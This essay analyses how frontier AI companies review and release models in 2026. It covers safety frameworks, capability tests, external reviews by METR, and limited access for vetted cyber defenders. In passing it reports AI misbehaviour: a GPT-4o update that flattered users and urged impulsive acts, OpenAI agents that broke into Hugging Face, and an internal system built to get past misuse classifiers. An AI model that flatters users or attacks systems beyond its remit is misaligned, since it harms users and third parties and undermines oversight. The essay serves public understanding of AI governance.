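The gap between what companies can use and what everyone else can use would also grow. It is already large. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of others. A company could use the same abilities to develop its next model while competitors, governments and the public had to guess how far ahead it was. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025)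 warned that companies might cut back external deployment to gain a competitive advantage. A company doing this could give safety as its reason, and outsiders would have little way to check.

The case for limiting a model to internal use is fairly strong if the model is safe in the hands of trained staff but would help criminals, at least until better safeguards exist. It is weak if the model's developers can't control it, because internal use gives the model access to the company's code and computers and to the training of its successors. Employees who think they have built such a model have a better argument for also restricting its use inside the company, or for not training the next one.

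## How companies decide whether a model may leave the company

Before an AI company releases a new model, it normally holds a release review. Specialists test the model for dangerous abilities, check its safeguards and write up their findings. Senior executives then decide whether to approve general access, approve it with some uses blocked, limit the model to chosen users, or delay the release.

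The company's frontier safety framework sets the rules for this review. This written policy describes which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards those capabilities require. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Laws such as California's SB 53 now require large developers to publish a framework, but the companies still write most of the contents and can revise them.

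### What the reviewers look at

When a model refuses to answer a question about weapons, testers don't learn whether it knows the answer, and a determined user may later get past the refusal. Anthropic therefore also tested a "helpful-only" version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had no safeguards. For the automated chemical and biological tests, Anthropic reported the highest score that any version reached, to better estimate the most the model could do.

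Testers can also underestimate a model by not trying hard enough. For these tests, Anthropic gave the model suitable tools, studied where it failed and improved the prompts. Anthropic (2026) admits in a 2024 entry in the policy's update log that some earlier evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.

Automated tests are quick, but a dangerous project may take months and go wrong at many points. To study longer projects, Anthropic used red teaming and uplift trials. In red teaming, experts probe the model for dangerous help and judge its quality. Uplift trials measure how much the model helps people with a task. In one trial, biology PhD graduates tried to plan a catastrophic scenario. Every plan had critical flaws, whereas experts consistently produced largely feasible plans. The red teamers found the model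 good at combining published research but poor at telling workable ideas from unworkable ones. Anthropic concluded that the model could make capable people more dangerous but could not yet replace the rare experts needed for a new kind of weapon.

Because these methods are slow, Anthropic had to run them on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview, and relied on the automated scores to argue that the final version had similar abilities. Larger studies take even longer. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk, but that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

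Outsiders supply some of the evidence. METR and Epoch AI, two research groups that measure AI capabilities, tested Mythos Preview before its release, and so did several government organizations. In one test, Mythos Preview found four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning problem. The testers estimated that this would take an experienced research engineer between several days and a week. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, found two. In another test, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but failed against a simulated industrial system. Limits on time and computing cut both tests short, so the model may be capable of more.

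Anthropic included these findings in its own risk assessment. The testers had no vote on the release.

### When a model passes every test

Easy tests of AI research ability are useful mainly while models still fail them. A model that fails a simple research task is unlikely to automate AI research soon, but the company learns much less from a pass, because real research is longer and messier than a test.

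Mythos Preview passed nearly all of these tests. It solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from the hacking benchmark Cybench, on all ten attempts at each. It also exceeded Anthropic's thresholds on the tasks the company had used to show that earlier models could not greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic still published some of those scores for comparison but no longer used them in its decision.

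Those tasks had helped to determine whether AI was doubling the pace of AI progress, which is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. At twice the pace, it would be 81-fold, because two ninefold gains would multiply within a single year.

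Without usable tests, Anthropic turned to indirect evidence. It combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index and found that its models were recently improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the trend. That looks like a doubling of the pace. Anthropic argued that human researchers deserved the credit, because the people behind the main advances said in interviews that AI had not helped them significantly. It called the interviews its most direct evidence and also the hardest to support in public, since the details were sensitive, though external reviewers saw more of them. I would not put too much weight on these interviews, since people don't always know how much a tool contributed to an idea they think of as their own.

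Anthropic also surveyed its technical employees, who said that the model made them about four times as productive on average. Anthropic estimated that this less than doubled overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that those numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, but it did not do so.

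Anthropic relied mostly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of applying the policy. The officer talked to employees, watched their work, and concluded that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. It admitted that its assessments "increasingly rely on subjective judgments", and that it had found oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model.

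A subjective judgment can still be a good one, because people who have worked with a model for weeks may know its limits better than any benchmark can show. But outsiders can't reproduce the judgment, and the person making it works for the company that wants to sell the model.

Anthropic has also found the threshold hard to define. It clarified the wording in April 2026 and revised it in July, adding that the threshold is not met if AI speeds up research while other factors slow overall progress by as much. On 10 November, the company stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single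 model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's current rules are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the newest version on 2 December. They center on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and some internal ones. In it, Anthropic describes what the models can do, what safeguards it uses, how much risk remains and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

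Anthropic doesn't time its Risk Reports to model releases, so when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of how the model changes the risks, usually in the system card. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on that analysis.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is an example of such an argument. It rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report lists the claims separately, so readers can look for the weakest one. The section also includes Claude's review of the assessment, a slightly odd choice because the report is about whether Claude models are trustworthy.

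Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report, and colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with developing or releasing models. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. Neither the board nor the trust normally has to approve the decision.

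They must approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. This approval is probably the most useful check in the policy, because any company can argue that its model adds little danger when competitors sell similar ones. If every company accepts that argument, the total risk can keep growing while each release looks harmless. Anthropic must also say openly when it thinks the absolute risk is significant, even if its own share is small.

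Anthropic must get an external review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is redacted so heavily that a reader could not judge its conclusions, or when the trust asks for one. The reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust approves the choice. They see nearly everything and may publish their disagreements.

The timing weakens this review because the chief executive and the officer may already have acted before the comments arrive. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to finish the external review before the board and trust consider a report, but has not promised to.

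It is also unclear whether the November announcement triggered this requirement. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic has now declared the threshold met without naming a current model that crosses it. A strict reader could say that a review is not yet required, although that reading would defeat much of the requirement's purpose.

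Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them see the complete Risk Report, and the rest of the regular staff see a lightly redacted version. Before July, all regular staff were supposed to see the full text. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and Anthropic may not use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

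### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI more directly ties the safeguards a model needs to its framework's High and Critical thresholds. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company says a model at the High threshold could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical threshold could open new routes.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the safeguards. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. Like Anthropic's experts, the group has influence but no veto. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major launches, and OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay them.

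In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its April 2025 framework after an upcoming model, Astra, came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The dispute matters because an advisory group can't do much without people to prepare its evidence.

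OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how the thresholds work in practice. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI was confident that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, given suitable tools and access, find new flaws and build working attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI labelled Critical, and the company required stronger safeguards for its release.

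Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels to mark abilities that it thinks could cause severe harm. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before an external launch. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an assessment in which the company identifies risks, analyzes the model's capabilities and explicitly decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026, version 3.1 of its safety framework added Tracked Capability Levels in certain areas.

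| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025, with a rewrite under way in August 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
| What happens at a threshold | Anthropic reports on the risk, applies the safeguards it has promised and recommends further ones for the whole industry | High models need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development | The company reviews a safety case before an external launch |
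| Who decides | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | The company's internal governance bodies |
| When others step in | The board and trust must approve a case that relies heavily on marginal risk | A board committee can delay a launch | Not comparable, because approval already rests with governance bodies |

All three companies make the decision internally. OpenAI's rules come closest to setting requirements that a model must meet before release, but OpenAI's own leaders decide what is sufficient to meet them. Anthropic's current rules put more emphasis on explaining the decision publicly.

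### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general access, largely because of its hacking abilities. Defenders could use those abilities to repair their systems, but if the model were available to everyone, attackers could use them too.

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for hacking. It also defines catastrophe very narrowly, giving existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples, so a wave of expensive hacks could fall well short. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic uses a separate definition of large-scale harm that starts at more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage.

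Mythos Preview looked acceptable under Anthropic's release policy. The company judged the overall catastrophic risk to be low and thought the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even with general access. The most consequential release decision it had announced was made on grounds outside that policy.

This reflects well on Anthropic's judgment, but it also suggests that written thresholds are an incomplete guide. People write thresholds for dangers they can foresee, and a model may turn out to be dangerous in another way first. A company that treated its framework as a full list of reasons to hold a model back could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking a rule.

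When a company decides at its own discretion, outsiders have little to rely on. Anthropic held its model back, but its policy would also have allowed a release, and a future chief executive might choose one. A written threshold makes a company's response more predictable, though not necessarily more cautious. OpenAI's framework already said that a Critical model needed stronger safeguards, so the public had more to go on when Astra showed similar abilities four months later. But the framework did not require OpenAI to keep Astra from the public, and OpenAI planned a release. Safeguards may also have improved during those four months.

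### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels, regardless of what competitors did. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this commitment with two lists of safeguards. The first contains those Anthropic plans to use whatever other companies do. The second contains stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone.

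Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had expected thresholds to produce clear evidence that would persuade other companies and governments to act, but models entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity". They passed the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not good evidence that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and American politics had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.

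Some of the safeguards may also be more than any single company can achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND on protecting model weights, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have written easier requirements for its higher safety levels and then met them, but thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

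Its deeper argument is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. On this view, a promise to stop alone could make the world more dangerous.

The case against the change is that a safety promise matters most when keeping it requires sacrifice. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it probably could not achieve the later safeguards alone, and made the promise anyway. It withdrew the promise before reaching the levels at which it might have had to stop. Any company, including a careless one, could also use the argument about careless competitors.

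The new policy commits Anthropic to delay in unusual conditions. Anthropic must delay if necessary when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must also do so when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that its risks are contained, and Anthropic does not meet their standard. Neither condition covers a close race between companies with uneven safeguards, which is roughly the situation today. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

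In return, Anthropic added regular Risk Reports and a published roadmap of safety goals. The company now has to explain itself more often and in more detail, and to admit where its safeguards fall short of what it recommends for the industry. Version 3.1 also made clear that Anthropic may still pause when the policy doesn't require it.

Whether this was a good trade depends largely on whether anyone acts on the disclosures. The old promise had a weakness, since Anthropic had left the safeguards for its higher levels mostly undefined, which left little to hold the company to. Still, it put the burden on Anthropic to show that it could proceed safely. Under the new policy, the company can report a serious risk, explain why it is going ahead and remain in compliance. The critics seem right that this is a substantial loss, even if Anthropic is right that it could not have kept the old promise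 in full.

### The pause of November 2026

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models on its own anyway. Amodei announced the pause on 30 November and attributed it to problems with the company's misuse classifiers, the separate models that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. CyberScoop quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

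The Mythos Preview system card helps explain why inadequate classifiers could stop a release. Anthropic monitored suspicious requests from a small group of vetted partners but did not block them, because defenders needed to do much of the same work as attackers. For models with general access, it planned to block clearly malicious work, such as building computer worms, and in most cases high-risk work that can also have honest uses, such as developing exploits. General access therefore depends on classifiers that can stop attackers without making the model useless to everyone else. A harmful request that gets past the classifiers can do more damage with a more capable model, so classifiers that were good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next.

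Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company met a goal of building an internal system at least as good at getting past its biological-weapons classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. This improvement may have contributed to the pause, since better testing tends to reveal more problems, but Anthropic has not said so.

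Press coverage often confused the pause with a separate decision, although a company could resolve the problem behind either one without resolving the other. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a halt to general release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mostly describes Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by six weeks so it could improve alignment and the security of its weights.

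Nolan also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. Those moves make the announcements more credible because they take people away from other work. The company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened that day, so investors did not obviously punish it for slowing down. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it counts slightly against the idea that no company can afford to pause alone.

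The pause is in tension with the reasoning behind version 3.0. Anthropic had argued that stopping alone might let less careful developers take the lead, and then accepted that risk in a close race. Amodei replies that a leading company can move others toward better practices by example, because customers and job applicants notice. He opposes a complete halt to AI development but favors slowing down. On that view, a short, voluntary pause can be useful even though a binding promise to stop would be unwise.

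As with Mythos Preview, outsiders can't check the standard used to make the decision. The policy requires classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as Anthropic's first set. Amodei was applying a stricter standard to more capable models, but he did not specify in his explanation what error rate or test score would meet it. Publishing exact scores might help attackers, but Anthropic could tell an embedded evaluator in advance what result would end the pause and let the evaluator confirm publicly that the classifiers had reached it.

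## Cases in which internal review failed or was disputed

Companies rarely explain how a release review went wrong. OpenAI did so in spring 2025, after it had to withdraw a ChatGPT update days after releasing it. Most of what the public knows about other failed or disputed reviews comes from journalists, former employees and outside evaluators, and the companies' accounts often differ.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

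In April 2025, GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had updated it several times since May 2024, mostly to adjust its personality and make it more helpful. The company began rolling out another such update on 24 April and finished the next day.

The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users by flattering them and agreeing with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted the same week, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Some of them used it for advice on deeply personal matters, so the flattery was a safety problem as well as an irritation.

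OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and adjusting the model toward higher scores. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which probably rewarded agreement because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

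The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks.

| Check | What OpenAI looks for | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of questions about math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Spot checks by experts, or "vibe checks" | Whether the model seems helpful and respectful in long use | Some testers felt that its behavior was slightly off |
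| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no failure |
| A/B test | Whether a small group of users prefers the new version to the old one | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at this stage, although its Model Spec, the written description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged the behavior. The company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the release process did not yet include that work.

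OpenAI launched an update that had scored well, even though a few expert testers felt something was wrong with it, and later called this the wrong decision. Only the safety evaluations could normally block a launch, so the testers' concerns carried less weight. OpenAI also tested for problems such as deception and made-up facts, but mostly to track progress.

OpenAI gave two explanations. In the first, it blamed the failure on giving too much weight to short-term feedback, which makes it sound like a training error. In the second, it disclosed that testers had been uneasy and that it had overruled them, although it said nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. The Decoder later reported that the team responsible for the model's tone had called the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, and that management went ahead because users in the A/B test came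 back more often. If that is right, OpenAI had found the problem before launch and a better test would have added little.

After the launch, OpenAI spent two days monitoring how people used the update and what they said about it. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it ran the model on its own servers.

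The A/B test was already a small staged release, and its results favored the update. A longer or larger test would probably have produced the same result, since flattery tends to raise the scores that OpenAI was collecting. But a slower rollout would have limited the damage. OpenAI went from a small test to all users in about a day. If only one user in twenty had received the update that weekend, that would still have been some 25 million people a week, enough to generate complaints, and the other 95 percent would have kept the older model.

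OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give spot checks more weight, and sometimes run an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model and comment on it directly. It had not announced the April update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small changes in future.

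The alpha phase improves on an A/B test because volunteers can explain what is wrong with an answer instead of just clicking on it. The first promise matters more but is harder to check, because OpenAI's managers still decide how much a tester's unease should count, and they are also responsible for the product's growth.

### Testing against a launch date

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for the original GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. One employee told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

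In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers less time than before. Testers had spent about six months on GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3, a newer model, had less than a week. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

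OpenAI is right that automation can shorten testing. A company can run thousands of automated questions overnight, and taking longer doesn't make a test better. But experts who probe a model by hand need time to learn what it can do. One discovery about GPT-4 took two months, and a week of testing would have missed it. Faster testing also doesn't justify setting a launch date before the results are known.

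Outside testers still work quickly. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, half the minimum in the European Union's code of practice. It ran only a few tests of its own and relied for most of its evidence on Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. This is a sensible way to use the time, but an evaluator who depends on the developer's evidence is less likely to find something the developer has missed.

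Staged release can recover some of the lost time if the company keeps testing while access is limited and is willing to stop the release. OpenAI held back some of GPT-4o's audio and video features in 2024 to work on their safety. But if managers fix the date of every stage in advance, they can rush several reviews instead of one. The better remedy is to let someone who isn't responsible for the launch set a minimum testing period and extend it if necessary.

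### Safety documents that arrived after the model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety results. A six-page model card, a document similar to a system card, followed about three weeks later. Critics complained that it left out most of what they wanted to know about dangerous capabilities. Google took over a month to publish more detailed results.

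Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model internally, and that it planned to publish the card once the model became generally available. But within days of the launch, Google had opened the model to free users of its Gemini app. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, where AI developers promised to be open about how they test their models. Google maintained that it was honoring its commitments.

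Google published the model card three weeks after the launch, and until then nobody outside the company could tell how good its review had been. The delay does not show that the review was poor, since Google may have finished its tests before the launch and been slow to write them up. But buyers, journalists and other researchers formed their view of the model during those weeks, and a safety document has much less influence once people have decided to use the product.

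More staging would not have helped, because Google gave staging as its reason for the delay. A company can call almost any release experimental or a preview, and postpone its paperwork until a later stage that may matter less. The fix is to base the deadline on when the public can first use a model, whatever the company calls the release. A company could adopt that rule voluntarily, but the rule would be easier to trust if someone else enforced it, as some laws now provide.

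### Risk reports that outsiders found too favorable

Failures are hardest to see from outside when a company follows its procedure, publishes on time and reaches a conclusion that is too reassuring. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic because it has let outsiders examine its risk reports more closely than most companies have. This doesn't show that its reports are worse than other companies'.

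METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but thought the report did not show this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR also objected that the argument did not account for a large speed-up in AI research before full automation. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

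That speed-up became the main dispute over the August report, because a doubling of the pace would cross the threshold in Anthropic's policy. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable gain from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in a private version that METR also read. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

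METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold that Anthropic's policy uses as an early warning. METR and Anthropic therefore disagree mainly about whether Anthropic should have raised the alarm in August.

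METR also published its own estimate of the pace that day. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. That range is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below two, so it matters whether a company that can't tell assumes it has crossed a threshold. In August OpenAI treated its Astra model as potentially Critical because it could not rule that out, while Anthropic reported that it had not reached its threshold. OpenAI's approach seems better for early warning, since a warning is of little use if it comes only once everyone is certain.

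Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of the evaluators at METR, went further than they did, arguing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the line. She did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She also estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power, so if only the methods speed up, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty, she used a range of 2 to 3. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the gain in labor has to be roughly the square of the gain in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also become harder to find, which raises her estimate for today to about 10 times.

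Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which fits. In April they had estimated about four times, at the bottom of Cotra's range, and Anthropic had concluded that overall progress had less than doubled. That conclusion was reasonable at the time, but it left little room for further gains. Self-reports are weak evidence either way. In its review of the February report, METR cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

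Anthropic changed its position quickly. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November, five days after METR's reports, it declared the threshold met based on expected future models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies to a speed-up that the company either observes or expects. But the same wording makes the August report harder to defend. Anthropic found it plausible that the speed-up was already past two and had better models on the way, so it had good reason to expect to pass two soon.

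A staged release of the July models would not have revealed how fast Anthropic's research was moving, even after a year of customer use, because the evidence was in internal benchmark scores, training data and interviews. Only someone with access to that evidence and no stake in the conclusion could have challenged the company's interpretation of it.

The public has to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to keep details from competitors, but it doesn't explain why a government should not see them. Mowshowitz, who praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, thinks Congress should subpoena the full report.

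The terms of such reviews improved during the autumn. Anthropic could edit METR's September summary of its Mythos 5.1 tests, though METR signed off on the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the November reports, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers when a redaction affected an important finding.

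*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, highlights an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company itself eventually discovered. Anthropic then viewed its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons less favorably. It deserves some credit for reporting this, but for most of a year it had judged that risk on a mistaken view of its safeguards. Wider use of a model is a poor way to find such a gap, since people who get a dangerous answer past a filter have no reason to report it. Frequent tests of the live system would be more likely to catch it.

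### The resignation of David Robinson

On 3 October 2026 David Robinson announced in an essay in The Atlantic that he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, adds that he led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework. He thought the trouble lay in the company's culture, which he called broken, rather than in its rules.

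Robinson alleged that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next without enough time for care. He mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's name for releasing systems, watching what goes wrong and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with several independent layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

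OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. That is too general to answer Robinson's charge, but the company could point to what The News International reports it did in the weeks before the essay: it cancelled a new model because testing found safety problems, and it stopped training its most advanced models. A company that cared only about the next launch would probably have done neither. Robinson might reply that OpenAI acted after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which is the pattern he described.

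Robinson's resignation is good evidence that an experienced insider had lost confidence in the process, but it doesn't show how many colleagues agreed. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers became public the same week. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, responded that outsiders couldn't judge whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what kind of information was involved. No report has connected the dismissals to Robinson's departure. Still, employees who are unsure what they may safely share will be more cautious about raising concerns, and several of the failures above became known only because employees talked.

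Robinson's criticism applies much better to some failures than to others. Trial and error worked fairly well for the sycophantic GPT-4o, since users noticed the fault within days and OpenAI could restore the old version. It worked badly for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the first sign of trouble was a break-in at another company by models OpenAI had not released. Adding more stages to a release does not prevent harm that happens before the first stage.

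Robinson also argued that new rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture. His comparison with nuclear plants suggests that rules and laws are still necessary, since plant operators are careful partly because a regulator can shut them down. In 2026, the people who could stop an OpenAI launch still worked for OpenAI or sat on its board.

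## Limited release to vetted users and the move to general access

A release review can approve a model for only some users. If a model would help both defenders and attackers, the company can give selected defenders access while it works on safeguards for a wider release. AI companies now do this mainly with models that are good at hacking.

This kind of limited release is meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented attempt, and enough information is now available to estimate how long the head start lasted and how quickly defenders made repairs in the first weeks.

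### Choosing and checking users

Anthropic chose the first outside users of Mythos Preview and announced them on 7 April 2026 as members of Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they included eleven partners, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Because so many people rely on that software, repairing it also protects people who never use the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

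Hand-picking users is manageable with 50 organizations but not with thousands. On 6 October Anthropic opened its Mythos models to applicants through an expanded version of a program it had used for less powerful models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, and Glasswing members moved to the highest.

| Tier | What it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
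|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits and other attack tools | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized break-in tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

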